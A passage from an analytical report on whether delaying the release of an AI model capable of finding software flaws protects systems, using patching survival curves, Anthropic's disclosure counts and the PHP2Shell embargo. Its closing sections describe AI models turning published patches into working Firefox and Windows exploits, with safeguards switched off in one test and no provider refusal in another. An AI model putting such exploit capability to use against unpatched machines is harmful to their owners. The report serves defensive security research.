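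Those ordinary computers make up a large part of the Qualys data, which helps explain the nine-day median. Qualys looked separately at 52 prominent KEV vulnerabilities. For those on laptops, desktops and other user devices, the median time to repair was consistently under 14 days, and some of these vulnerabilities had more than 12 million records each. Servers and network equipment took far longer, with medians of 125 days for a flaw in WebLogic, Oracle's software for running business applications, and 232 days for one in IOS XE, the operating system on many Cisco routers and switches. Because the nine-day median gives each machine equal weight, it mostly reflects the most numerous kind, and an organization could match it while leaving its routers unpatched for most of a year.

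Even for a single flaw, the median repair time may be a poor guide to how long the slowest repairs take. Half the instances of Spring4Shell, a flaw in a popular toolkit for writing Java applications, were fixed within 49 days, but the average was 266 days. For SpoolFool, a flaw in the Windows printing service, the median was 13 days and the average was 62. In both cases, a minority of very slow repairs raised the average.

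Tenable, like Qualys, sells vulnerability scanning and gave Verizon data. Its *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) sorts KEV vulnerabilities by type of product and reports that in nearly every category, more than half of the affected machines were unremediated. Development tools were worst, followed by the software that runs virtual machines and the software that technicians use to manage computers remotely. This result looks incompatible with the Qualys curves, since owners in the Qualys data had closed 91% of instances by the end of observation.

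Part of the explanation may be that Tenable compared categories. A development tool on a few thousand machines counts as much as an operating system on millions. If owners patch the operating system well and the less common products badly, most categories can look poorly patched even though most machines are patched well. In its article, Tenable doesn't say how many machines are in each category or how long it watched them, so this explanation is hard to check. The two companies also have different customers.

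Limiting a study to the KEV catalog also shortens the measured patching time, because a listing gives owners a reason to hurry. Edwards found that the median time to fix other vulnerabilities was about three and a half times as long. Some of that gap comes from severity, since nearly 60% of the KEV vulnerabilities in the sample had the highest severity rating, compared with 30% of the rest. But among top-rated vulnerabilities, organizations fixed the KEV ones 2.6 times as fast. For medium-severity vulnerabilities, being in the catalog made almost no difference.

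This matters for a release delay because most flaws that a withheld model helps defenders find won't be in the catalog. If maintainers publish a patch before anyone attacks, owners receive an ordinary update, without the warning that comes with a KEV listing. Those patches may therefore spread more slowly than the Qualys curves and Verizon's 43 days indicate.

The evidence on ordinary vulnerabilities is older. Besides Bitsight's 621 days from 2023, it includes an analysis by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute that predates the KEV catalog. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) cites this analysis to justify predicting attacks over a 12-month period. The analysis used data from almost 300 companies and included vulnerabilities whether or not attackers had exploited them. The median time from discovery to remediation was 100 days, and the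 companies took 392 days to remediate 75%. They may have become faster since then, but the Qualys data can't show whether they did, because it covers only KEV vulnerabilities.

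## Turning patching times into protection bought per day of delay

A survival curve makes it possible to estimate how many machines will still be vulnerable on the day a withheld model comes out. The calculation below is original: the patching data come from published studies, but the formula and its results don't. It uses four quantities:

- D is the length of the release delay in days.
- L is the patch lag, the number of days from the start of the delay until maintainers publish a patch.
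- S(t) is the share of vulnerability instances still open t days after the patch comes out.
- q is the share of relevant vulnerabilities that get a patch before the release. A vulnerability is relevant if the withheld model would help attackers exploit it.

The share of instances still open on release day is then:

open share = (1 − q) + q × S(D − L)

The first part, 1 − q, covers vulnerabilities that still have no patch, so every affected machine is exposed. The second part covers vulnerabilities that have a patch, on machines whose owners haven't installed it.

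Suppose a withheld model would help attackers exploit ten vulnerabilities, each present on 100 machines, which makes 1,000 vulnerable instances. The delay lasts 63 days. Maintainers publish patches for eight of the vulnerabilities on day 33, which leaves owners 30 days to install them. If 40% of instances are still open 30 days after a patch is published, the open share on release day is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 52%. Attackers could then use the model against 520 of the 1,000 instances, including 200 that have no patch available and 320 whose owners have not installed the patch.

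### A 63-day delay

For a 63-day delay like Anthropic's, the most favourable assumption is that maintainers publish every patch on the first day, so L = 0 and q = 1. The open share is then S(63). A straight line between the latest Qualys figures for day 28 (35.0%) and day 91 (20.6%) gives 27%.

Other studies found much longer medians, but a median gives only one point on a survival curve. The simplest way to fill in the rest is to assume exponential decay, with owners patching the same fraction of the remaining open instances every day. If the median is m days, the share still unpatched after t days is S(t) = 0.5^(t/m). Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, assumed this kind of decay with a median of about 100 days. The table adds the two medians that Edwards measured and shows the effect of doubling the delay.

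| Patching data | Open after 63 days | Open after 126 days |
|---|---|---|
| Qualys curve, 2024–25 | 27% | 18% |
| 100-day median (Lohn and Jackson) | 65% | 42% |
| 174-day median (Edwards, KEV vulnerabilities) | 78% | 61% |
| 621-day median (Edwards, other vulnerabilities) | 93% | 87% |

Doubling the delay from 63 to 126 days helps most with the 100-day median, where it lowers the open share by another 23 percentage points. On the Qualys curve, owners have done most of their patching by day 63, so the extra time lowers the share by only nine points. With the 621-day median, owners patch so slowly that it falls by only six. Moderately slow patching is therefore a reason to make a delay longer, and the extra time is nearly useless only when patching is very slow.

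### Lohn and Jackson's model

Lohn and Jackson wanted to know whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. Their model of a newly disclosed vulnerability includes the time it takes to write the patch, to install it and to write an exploit.

In the data Lohn and Jackson used, 78% of patches existed before the vulnerability became public. For the other 22%, they fitted a Weibull distribution, which can describe work that slows down over time. About 63% of those late patches were out within 18 days, but some took far longer, because developers were less likely to fix a flaw that had already waited a long time. For installation, they used exponential decay with a time constant of 144 days, which gives the 100-day median. For exploits, they used a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. Under that curve, about 55% of vulnerabilities have an exploit by day 63.

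In this model, a machine is exploitable if it lacks the patch and an exploit exists. For vulnerabilities disclosed before a patch was available, the share of machines that are exploitable peaks at 41% after 55 days and falls to 8.5% after a year.

Lohn and Jackson then changed the speed of each step. Writing patches instantly made little difference, because installation causes most of the delay. According to CSET's *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, a one-page summary from the Georgetown University centre where they worked, instant patches and instant exploits together would leave 30% more systems exposed on day 100. CSET adds that installing patches five times faster would lower peak exposure by about 25% and cut exposure on day 100 "by 400 percent", which presumably means to about a quarter. In terms of this model, a release delay postpones the day when attackers can write exploits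 almost instantly. Lohn and Jackson cautioned that the inputs were too uncertain for precise projections.

The 100-day median is also old. It comes from *The Attack of the Clones*, in which Nappa, Johnson and colleagues studied programs such as web browsers, media players and document readers. The study used five years of data from 8.4 million computers, according to a 2015 announcement from UMIACS at the University of Maryland, *Research Paper by Dumitras Presented at IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy*. Owners in the recent Qualys data repaired user devices much faster, so an estimate of 65% still open is probably too high for this kind of software today, though it may be about right for servers.

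Exponential decay fits the evidence badly. A curve that matches the Qualys figure of 35.0% of instances still open on day 28 would fall to 3.3% by day 91, when 20.6% were actually open. After a year, it would leave about 600 instances open instead of 47 million. The older Kenna and Cyentia data that Jacobs and colleagues cited also fit it badly. With a median of 100 days, exponential decay would close 75% in 200 days, but companies took 392.

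*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) likewise found that the time vulnerabilities stay open has a heavy tail, meaning that very long cases are much more common than they would be under exponential decay. A burst of new vulnerabilities therefore affects the number of open ones long after the burst ends.

A curve with a long tail must fall faster at first to reach the same median. A Weibull curve through both Kenna and Cyentia points leaves 58% open after 63 days, compared with 65% under exponential decay. For the same reason, the exponential figures for the 174-day and 621-day medians are probably too high, so a 63-day delay may protect more systems than they suggest.

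### Patches that arrive late or not at all

If maintainers take 14 days to produce a patch, owners have 49 days to install it before the model's release, and the Qualys curve implies that 30% of instances are still open by then. That is only three percentage points more than with no lag. But if maintainers take 56 days, owners have one week, and 68% of instances are still open.

An average lag can hide this effect. Suppose maintainers publish half the patches on day 0 and the other half on day 56. The average lag is 28 days, for which the formula gives 33% still open. Calculating the two halves separately gives 27% and 68%, or 48% overall. The late patches raise the share still open by more than the early ones lower it, because the curve is steepest just after publication.

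If many vulnerabilities have no patch by release day, installation speed hardly matters. The table shows the open share after 63 days for several values of q and L, calculated from the latest Qualys curve.

| Share patched before release (q) | No lag | 14-day lag | 56-day lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27% | 30% | 68% |
| 50% | 64% | 65% | 84% |
| 20% | 85% | 86% | 94% |
| 10% | 93% | 93% | 97% |

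When maintainers have patched only 10% of the relevant vulnerabilities, at least 90% of instances remain open, even if every owner installs every patch immediately. In that case, a developer who wants the delay to protect more people would do better to help maintainers write patches than to urge owners to install them faster.

The table gives every vulnerability the same weight. Maintainers may fix the most dangerous or widespread flaws first, and a low q would then exaggerate the remaining danger. Unlike patched flaws, unpatched ones may be unknown to attackers. That secrecy protects the affected machines until the release, when attackers can start using the model to look for the same flaws.

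### The return on each extra day

The Qualys curve also shows the value of lengthening a delay by one day, measured as the percentage-point fall in the open share that day. This value shrinks quickly as the delay grows.

| Days after KEV listing | Open share | Points per day | Instances closed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 85.8% to 68.1% | 2.5 | 13.3 million |
| 7 to 28 | 68.1% to 35.0% | 1.6 | 8.3 million |
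| 28 to 91 | 35.0% to 20.6% | 0.23 | 1.2 million |
| 91 to 182 | 20.6% to 13.4% | 0.08 | 0.4 million |
| 182 to 364 | 13.4% to 9.0% | 0.02 | 0.1 million |

A day of delay in the second or third week adds about seven times as much protection as a day in the second or third month, and about 65 times as much as a day in the second half of the year. The open share fell by only 0.7 percentage points in the last 84 days of the year.

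These returns depend on the time since the patch came out, which may differ from the time since the delay began. If all the patches came out on day 0, extending a 63-day delay by four weeks would lower the open share from 27% to 21%. If they came out on day 56, the same four weeks would lower it from 68% to 33%. A developer choosing a release date should check when maintainers published the most recent large batch of patches. Waiting three or four weeks after such a batch gives most of the benefit, however long the delay has lasted.

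N-days have the opposite problem. If a patch is already six months old when a 63-day delay begins, L is −182. The delay would lower the open share only from 13.4% to about 11%, because most owners who were going to install the patch would already have done so.

The formula assumes that owners patch at the same speed however many patches they receive. The Qualys data give some reason to doubt this, because owners slowed down in the latest cycle as their workload grew. A 63-day delay would have left 20% of instances open on the previous cycle's curve, compared with 27% on the latest one. Other things may also have changed between the cycles, but if a withheld model produces many more patches, owners may well patch more slowly during the delay.

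### Patches without a public alarm

So far, the calculation has treated the day CISA lists a vulnerability as the day its patch comes out. But when maintainers quietly fix a flaw during a release delay, there is no KEV listing to alert the public.

The share of instances that owners closed before CISA's listing fell from 16.6% to 12.1% in the latest cycle, although the number of these early closures rose by 30%. Abbasi attributes them to a minority of organizations that judge for themselves which flaws attackers are likely to use. Some probably resulted from routine updates.

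We can't tell from the 12.1% how fast people patch without an alarm, because we don't know how long the patches had been available. If CISA lists a flaw on the day its patch comes out, nobody can install the patch much before the listing. In Edwards' older sample, vulnerabilities with deadlines of one, two and three weeks had typically been public for six, three and ten months respectively before listing. If the Qualys vulnerabilities had similar histories, owners closed fewer instances in those months than in the first week after the alarm.

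Leaving the early closures out of the Qualys curve raises the open share after 63 days from 27% to about 31%.

Estimates of how much the alarm speeds up patching vary widely. CISA's *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* reported that remediation took nine days less on average for KEV vulnerabilities than for others, and 36 days less for internet-facing KEV vulnerabilities. If we subtract those days from the 63, 29% and 37% of instances are still open. Edwards found larger differences. If a quiet patch spreads 3.5 times as slowly, as in the full sample, 63 days bring only as much patching as 18 days after a KEV listing, and 51% of instances are still open. If we use the factor of 2.6 for the most severe vulnerabilities, 41% are still open.

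For quiet patches, a range of roughly 30% to 50% is more realistic than 27%, even if every patch is ready on the first day. This range rests on observational comparisons. CISA lists flaws that attackers use, so owners may hurry because of the attacks, news coverage or vendor warnings rather than the listing. A developer or vendor could issue a similar warning about an important patch before any attack, but the warning would also draw attackers' attention.

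### Time under attack

The open share describes a single day, so it misses another benefit of a delay. Attackers can't use the withheld model against any machine before the release, including those that nobody will ever patch. Qualys measures exposure over time by multiplying the number of vulnerable machines by the number of days each stays open, so 400 machines open for 100 days make 40,000 exposure-days.

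On the latest Qualys curve, the average instance is open for about 68 days of the first year after listing, and about 27 of those days fall within the first 63 days. If the model came out on the day of listing, attackers could use it during all 68 days that the average instance is open. A 63-day delay would cut that to 41 days, a reduction of about 40%. Nearly six of the 27 days removed come from the 9% of instances that are still open after a year, for which the delay only postpones the danger.

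By this measure, slower patching makes a delay more valuable. A 63-day delay removes about 51 days of exposure per instance when the median patching time is 100 days, and about 61 days when it is 621 days. Owners who patch slowly benefit from nearly every day of the delay, even though most of their machines are still unpatched when it ends.

The value of postponing an attack depends on the kind of attack. If spies would have read a company's email every day, a 63-day delay spares the company 63 days of spying. If criminals would have encrypted a hospital's files once, they may do it two months later instead, and the hospital gains only if it uses the time to patch, make backups or replace the machine. Attackers also have other tools during the delay. With the 100-day median, the delay removes 51 days, but on Lohn and Jackson's exploit curve, attackers would already have had exploits for about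 20 of them, so the real saving is about 31 days.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, adds the possibility that attackers obtain an equivalent model before the delay ends. In this model, defenders get an exclusive head start only if they finish deploying their protection before both that moment and the public release. The probability is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which attackers obtain a substitute, and τ is the length of the delay. Commey's illustrative rates imply that defenders take 146 days on average and attackers a little over a year. A 63-day delay then succeeds 33% of the time, compared with 35% if attackers never found a substitute. Over nine weeks, slow deployment is by far the larger obstacle. In another of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average and attackers three months.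 A one-year delay then has an 11% chance of success, and making it longer barely helps.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, calculated a best length for the delay. They modelled a game with weekly rounds in which a defender tries to find a flaw, then write, test and publish a patch. The attacker tries to exploit the same flaw, either by finding it independently or by working backwards from the published patch. Based on their estimated success rates, a defender with Mythos Preview takes about ten weeks on average to publish a patch for one flaw. Without using the patch, an attacker takes about 12 weeks to produce a working exploit with the older Opus 4.6, but only seven with Mythos Preview. The defender therefore tends to win the race during the delay, but to lose it if both sides get Mythos Preview at the same time.

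The best delay was 24 weeks (168 days) with two vulnerabilities to fix and 12 weeks with one. The 24-week delay reduced the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate release. Both results depend on an assumed cost of delay, and the success rates came from five expert personas played by GPT-5.1. Landolt and colleagues say their model supports giving defenders early access but can't determine a precise duration. The assumptions matter a lot. In Commey's model, the best delay was 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed.

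Landolt and colleagues also assume that owners install a patch at a steady pace and finish after nine weeks. They took this figure from an average remediation time of 63 days, but if owners patched at a steady pace and finished in 63 days, the average would be only about 32 days. On the Qualys curve, 27% of instances are still open at nine weeks, when the game has none. The game does allow time for writing the patch, which the most favourable 63-day calculation leaves out. At the game's estimated rates, the average patch for a flaw found with Mythos Preview would come out about a week after a 63-day delay ended.

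## Whether fixes are ready before the model is released

Anthropic published a progress count on 22 May 2026, day 45 of its 63-day delay. It had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 97 of them, or 6%. If the share was still that low on release day, most affected machines were exposed no matter how quickly their owners installed updates. The 6% combines severe flaws with minor ones and old reports with new ones, so it is easy to misread.

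### What Anthropic counted

About 50 Glasswing partners searched their own code and found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, most of them in the first month. Anthropic did not say how many the partners had fixed.

Separately, Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and it gave much more detail about that work:

| Open-source scan, 22 May 2026 | All severities | High or critical |
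|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the model | 23,019 | 6,202 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 530 |
| Patched | 97 | 75 |
| Patched and publicly recorded | 88 | 65 |

The totals for reports and patches of all severities come from Anthropic's public dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) quoted the dashboard in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to an open-source security mailing list.

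A candidate is a possible flaw reported by the model. Six outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic's own staff, checked 1,752 of the 6,202 severe candidates. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real and 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical in severity. If the same share of the unchecked candidates is severe, the scan had found nearly 3,900 severe flaws. The true number could be lower if the checkers started with the most convincing candidates, and Anthropic didn't explain how it chose which to check first.

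By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 confirmed severe vulnerabilities to maintainers but had not yet reported another 827, so maintainers could not start patching those. Some maintainers had asked to see findings immediately, so Anthropic also sent out 1,129 reports that no person had checked.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, counted the 1,596 reports among the 10,000 partner findings and concluded that less than 1% of all discoveries had a patch. That calculation divides the number of patches for open-source projects by the number of flaws in the partners' own software. A better calculation divides the 75 severe flaws that maintainers had patched by the roughly 3,900 that the scan had probably found, which gives about 2%.

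Maintainers had patched 14% of the severe flaws reported to them but only 2% of the others (22 of 1,066). They apparently patched the severe ones first, so the overall patch rate of 6% makes the remaining danger look somewhat worse than it was.

### Why the count was so low

Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were recent, and many maintainers had more reports than they could handle. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to search for those patches itself and probably missed a few.

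The share of flaws patched can depend heavily on the age of the reports. Suppose Anthropic sends out 100 reports every ten days, starting on day 0, and maintainers patch each flaw exactly 60 days after they hear of it. By day 65, Anthropic has sent seven batches and maintainers have patched only the first. The patched share is 100 out of 700, or 14%, the same as for severe flaws in May, even though the maintainers will eventually patch every flaw.

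Anthropic also said that a severe flaw took two weeks to patch on average, which is hard to reconcile with only 75 patches for 530 reports, or about 14%. If Anthropic had sent its reports at a steady rate from 7 April and every patch had taken two weeks, maintainers would have patched about 69% of the flaws by 22 May. The average must therefore cover only finished patches, unless nearly all the reports went out in the last two weeks of that period. It would then leave out the slowest repairs, just as Qualys' nine-day median leaves out the slowest installations.

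So the May count is weak evidence of how many of the flaws maintainers would eventually fix. But the value of delaying a release depends more on the share fixed by release day than on the final share, and Fable 5 came out only 18 days after the count. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 severe flaws in all the weeks before the count. To reach even half by the release, they would have needed to patch more than ten a day.

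The customary 90-day deadline for repairs, which Anthropic also uses, is longer than the nine-week delay. A project that received a report on 7 April and used the full 90 days would have released its patch on 6 July, almost four weeks after Fable 5 was released. Anthropic's policy also allows about 45 days between a patch and the publication of details, so that users have time to update. The company evidently expects the whole process to normally take longer than nine weeks.

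### Doubts about the data

The day before Fable 5 came out, a post on Schneier on Security called the shortage of patches "weird" and suggested there was "something fishy about the data". The post's main complaint was that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it.

The low patch count is weak evidence that anything is wrong, because a count taken so soon after the reports would be low anyway. The complaint about secrecy is stronger, because outsiders could look up only the 88 patched flaws that had a public record. For the rest, they had to rely on Anthropic and on security firms working with it. Anthropic can't describe an unpatched flaw without helping attackers, but it could publish the date of each report and each patch. Anyone could then draw a survival curve of how long patches take to write and see whether the backlog was shrinking.

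A commenter on the post relayed another blogger's question about why Anthropic didn't simply attach a patch to every report. Anthropic sells a tool, Claude Security, that proposes fixes, but maintainers still have to check that each one removes the flaw and doesn't break programs that depend on the old behaviour. That can be the hardest part of the job, as it was for PHP.

### Paid engineers and volunteers

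Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, nearly three times as many as the 281 projects that received Anthropic's reports had fixed in total. Firefox is also open source, but Mozilla has staff to work on it, and the people who ran the model could pass their findings straight to colleagues.

Other large vendors also sped up. Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls, contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Companies using Claude Security patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could pay to use. Anthropic attributed this speed to the companies fixing their own code instead of waiting for volunteers. It didn't say how severe the 2,100 flaws were, so some of the difference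 in speed may be because they were easier to fix.

The argument for a head start is fairly strong for companies like these, but much weaker for small projects. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of time, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. They were already dealing with many poor AI-written reports from other people.

PHP's security team has had the same trouble. Between 1 July and mid-October 2026, it published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The team uses AI to sort the reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch. Giving more people a model that finds flaws can therefore slow repairs unless someone also pays people to fix the flaws.

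### Ten weeks of secret work on PHP

More than 70% of websites use PHP, according to estimates cited in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit, pays several of the language's developers to work full time. Even so, they needed ten weeks to release a fix for the two vulnerabilities known as PHP2Shell, which could let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in.

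A PHP developer noticed the first signs of the main flaw in 2024, while fixing a problem that an outside audit had found. The security team worked out several possible fixes, but each had a serious drawback. Some would have broken existing programs, some would have given attackers new ways to crash servers, and others required changes to many third-party extensions. The team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree. Nobody had found a way to use the flaw in an attack, so other problems seemed more urgent, and work on it stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation later called this delay "a structural failure".

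Earlier in 2026 the Foundation had PHP scanned with Claude Mythos, but in its account it doesn't credit that scan with showing how dangerous the flaw was. *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled* (Krazit, 2026) explains that the breakthrough came through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to its restricted cybersecurity models. The security firm Calif began an audit under the programme on 30 July, and one of its researchers reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day, and the security company Wiz reported further ways to exploit it on 24 August.

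Everyone who worked on security at the Foundation then made fixing the fault their top priority. The developers proposed a fix on 25 September, 45 days after Calif's report, and finished the final version on 18 October, according to *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026). The fix changed 390 files because the same mistaken assumption ran through much of PHP's code. Volker Dusch, who handled communication for the team, said that missing a single place would have meant another release. His interview, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), credits three developers who worked on the code day and night.

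The PHP project publishes source code, but most people install a version that someone else has packaged, such as the ones from Debian and Red Hat or the official images on Docker Hub. These distributors needed the patch in advance so that their users could update as soon as the flaws became public. The PHP team also helped prepare fixes for old versions that it no longer supports, and worked with Cloudflare and other firewall vendors on rules to protect websites whose owners were slow to update. OpenAI and Wiz contacted the large cloud hosts that the team didn't know.

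PHP released the patches on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report. If a Glasswing partner had reported the same flaw on the first day of Anthropic's delay, and PHP had taken as long to patch it, the patch would have come out eight days after Fable 5 did.

### How the secret got out

The people working on PHP2Shell had agreed to keep quiet until Thursday 22 October. They almost managed it.

Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, reports the following account from Dan Lorenc, chief executive of Chainguard, a company that distributes ready-built software. On Friday 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night Chainguard found the flaw on its own, using its own tools and a frontier AI model with a basic prompt. It received the full details the next day and helped test the fixes.

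An attacker also knew of PHP2Shell by then. CJ Moses of Amazon wrote that one of the company's decoy servers had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaw, made through an anonymizing network, on 17 October, four days before the patches came out. Amazon said it is unclear how the attacker learned of the flaw (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

The secret leaked on Tuesday 20 October, when the two CVE numbers began to circulate online at about 15:00 UTC. Calif published a video of its attack by mistake, and copies remained after it took the video down. Another security company, watchTowr, confirmed that the flaws were real. The PHP team moved the release of the patches forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on Wednesday, but could not release them immediately because distributors were still packaging them, as Greig reported.

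Chainguard published software containing the fix at 07:41 UTC on Wednesday, more than six hours early. The PHP Foundation objected that attackers could now study the fix while everyone else was still waiting for it. Lorenc replied that the flaw was easy to find, that much of the story was already public, and that other security companies had confirmed attacks. Nils Adermann, a Foundation board member, denied the last point and said people had only been probing. Barnes sided with Adermann, arguing that no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it, because someone is always probing.

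Amazon's records support part of each account. Amazon saw new attempts from about 02:00 UTC on Wednesday, more than five hours before Chainguard published anything, so Chainguard did not trigger them. The attempts used different methods and probably came from several attackers. But Amazon couldn't tell whether any of them would have worked on a real system, and the PHP team knew of no working exploit in circulation when it released the patches. The headline of Arghire (2026), *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, is therefore a little too strong, because the evidence shows only attempts. The confirmed break-ins that Tsai lists came to light only after the patches came out.

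### How long a secret can last

The PHP vulnerability stayed secret for at least two months. Amazon recorded the first attempt to exploit it 67 days after Calif reported it, and the CVE numbers leaked three days later. Sixty-seven days would be enough for many repairs, including any that take the two weeks Anthropic reported, but the PHP fix was not quite ready by then.

An embargo can fail because someone who knows about the flaw leaks it or because someone else finds it. The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know. Adermann counted close to 100 vendors observing the embargo. If each of 100 vendors had a 1% chance of leaking, independently of the others, the chance of no leak would be about 37% (0.99^100). But excluding vendors would have left their users without a packaged update on the day the flaws became public.

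AI makes it easier for someone else to find the flaw. PHP's developers had known about the underlying problem since 2024 without finding a way to attack it. In August 2026, Calif and OpenAI reported the flaw on the same day. Both were looking for flaws in PHP at the time, so this doesn't show that an attacker would have found it just as soon. More worryingly, Chainguard found the flaw in one night, knowing only that something was coming in PHP. So when a good model is available, a rumour can do nearly as much damage as a leak of the details.

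PHP2Shell was unusual in how many websites it affected and how many companies had to cooperate to fix it. Two volunteers fixing a small program may find it much easier to keep the flaw secret, though they may also need longer to write the patch.

A release delay can help maintainers keep such secrets, because fewer people have a model that can turn a rumour into a working attack. The patching data doesn't capture this benefit, which lasts as long as the effective delay and is largest for slow repairs like PHP's.

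## What a published patch gives to attackers

Even if nobody breaks the embargo, it ends when the maintainers publish the patch, and attackers can then learn from the patch what was wrong. Suppose an update adds one line that makes a program reject file names longer than 255 characters. Anyone who compares the two versions learns that the old one accepts longer names and sees which part of the program to examine. Someone looking for unknown flaws, by contrast, has to search the whole program and may find nothing.

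Once a patch is published, owners who haven't installed it are worse off, because many more people can work out how to attack their machines. A fix published during a release delay therefore endangers some machines until their owners install it.

Experts used to need weeks to work out an attack from a patch, which gave owners time to update their systems. Xiao and colleagues note that the WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant patch in 2017. In 2020, the security company Mandiant examined 25 N-days (flaws that already had a patch) and found that 16 had taken a month or more to exploit. In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues reported how much Anthropic's models could shorten this process.

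### Anthropic's test on Firefox and Windows

The researchers took 18 security fixes that Mozilla had shipped in February and March for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Each model received the changed source code, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating and working copies of the program from before and after the fix. It had no internet access and did not get Mozilla's description of the flaw. The model first had to crash the old version without crashing the fixed one, which showed that it had found the right flaw. It then had to turn the crash into an exploit that could read a secret file.

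The Windows test used 21 flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft doesn't publish its source code, so the models had to work from the compiled programs that customers install, along with Microsoft's short public notice about each flaw. An exploit counted as successful if it gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. In both tests, each model had three attempts at each flaw.

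| | Firefox (18 patches) | Windows (21 patches) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview: crashes | 14 | 18 |
| Mythos Preview: working exploits | 8 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8: crashes | 11 | 15 |
| Opus 4.8: working exploits | 2 | 0 |

Opus 4.8 was the best of Anthropic's public models in these tests. It came close to Mythos Preview at causing crashes but fell far behind at turning them into exploits. Two older models each produced one Firefox exploit.

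Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in usage fees, or about $2,000 each. Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person without special expertise could now turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon.

Some of the exposure comes before users can install the fix. Firefox's source code is public, so a fix is visible as soon as Mozilla adds it, but users get it only with the next release. For the 18 patches, the median time between a fix becoming visible and its release was 19 days. Mythos Preview's first exploit was ready within an hour of the fix becoming visible, 18 days before Mozilla released the version that contained it. Even a user who installed every update on the first day would have been exposed for those 18 days.

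Anthropic waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing details of the vulnerability. The Firefox result also casts doubt on this precaution, because Mythos Preview built eight exploits even though none of the models in the test had those details. Withholding them may still slow less capable attackers, but it does little against someone with a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

Microsoft publishes a forecast of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, and many owners use such forecasts to decide what to patch first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview used 13 of those 14 to cause crashes, and built a full exploit for one in the "unlikely" group. Xiao and colleagues think the forecasts may have to change, because Microsoft calibrated them to what human researchers can do.

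These tests cover only part of a real attack. An attacker would still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The Firefox test ran the JavaScript engine without the barriers that the full browser puts around it, so a real attacker would have needed more than these exploits. The Windows flaws help only someone who can already run programs on the machine. Anthropic had also switched off the models' safeguards, and the times are for the fastest of the three attempts.

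### An open-weight model against the whole browser

The research group Epoch AI ran a more realistic test in the autumn, using an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, to attack the complete Firefox browser (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The Chinese developer Z.ai had launched the model in August. Among the models Z.ai tested on exploit writing, only Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

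GLM 5.3 had to build a web page that could read a file from a Firefox visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. It had up to 48 hours for each Firefox version and could use only information that was public when that version came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

The $1,000 covers only the final run. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. Someone starting from nothing would probably pay far more than $1,000 for the first success and much less for later ones, so the low price doesn't mean that any amateur can do this in a weekend. A criminal group that expected to attack many Firefox versions could spread the initial cost across them.

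Every successful attack on the most recent versions used an unpublished flaw as well as the one the patch revealed. Epoch reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, and Ament and colleagues expect that fix to make similar attacks harder. Because these attacks used both flaws, the result can't show how far GLM 5.3 would have got with the patch alone.

Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed, although Epoch spent around $100,000 on them too. Ament and colleagues call this weak evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. The failures do show that a published fix doesn't automatically lead to an exploit, since in October an attacker with GLM 5.3 and a large budget could still fail against Chrome.

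Epoch presented the task as a security exercise, and no provider of GLM 5.3, including Z.ai, blocked or refused any part of it.

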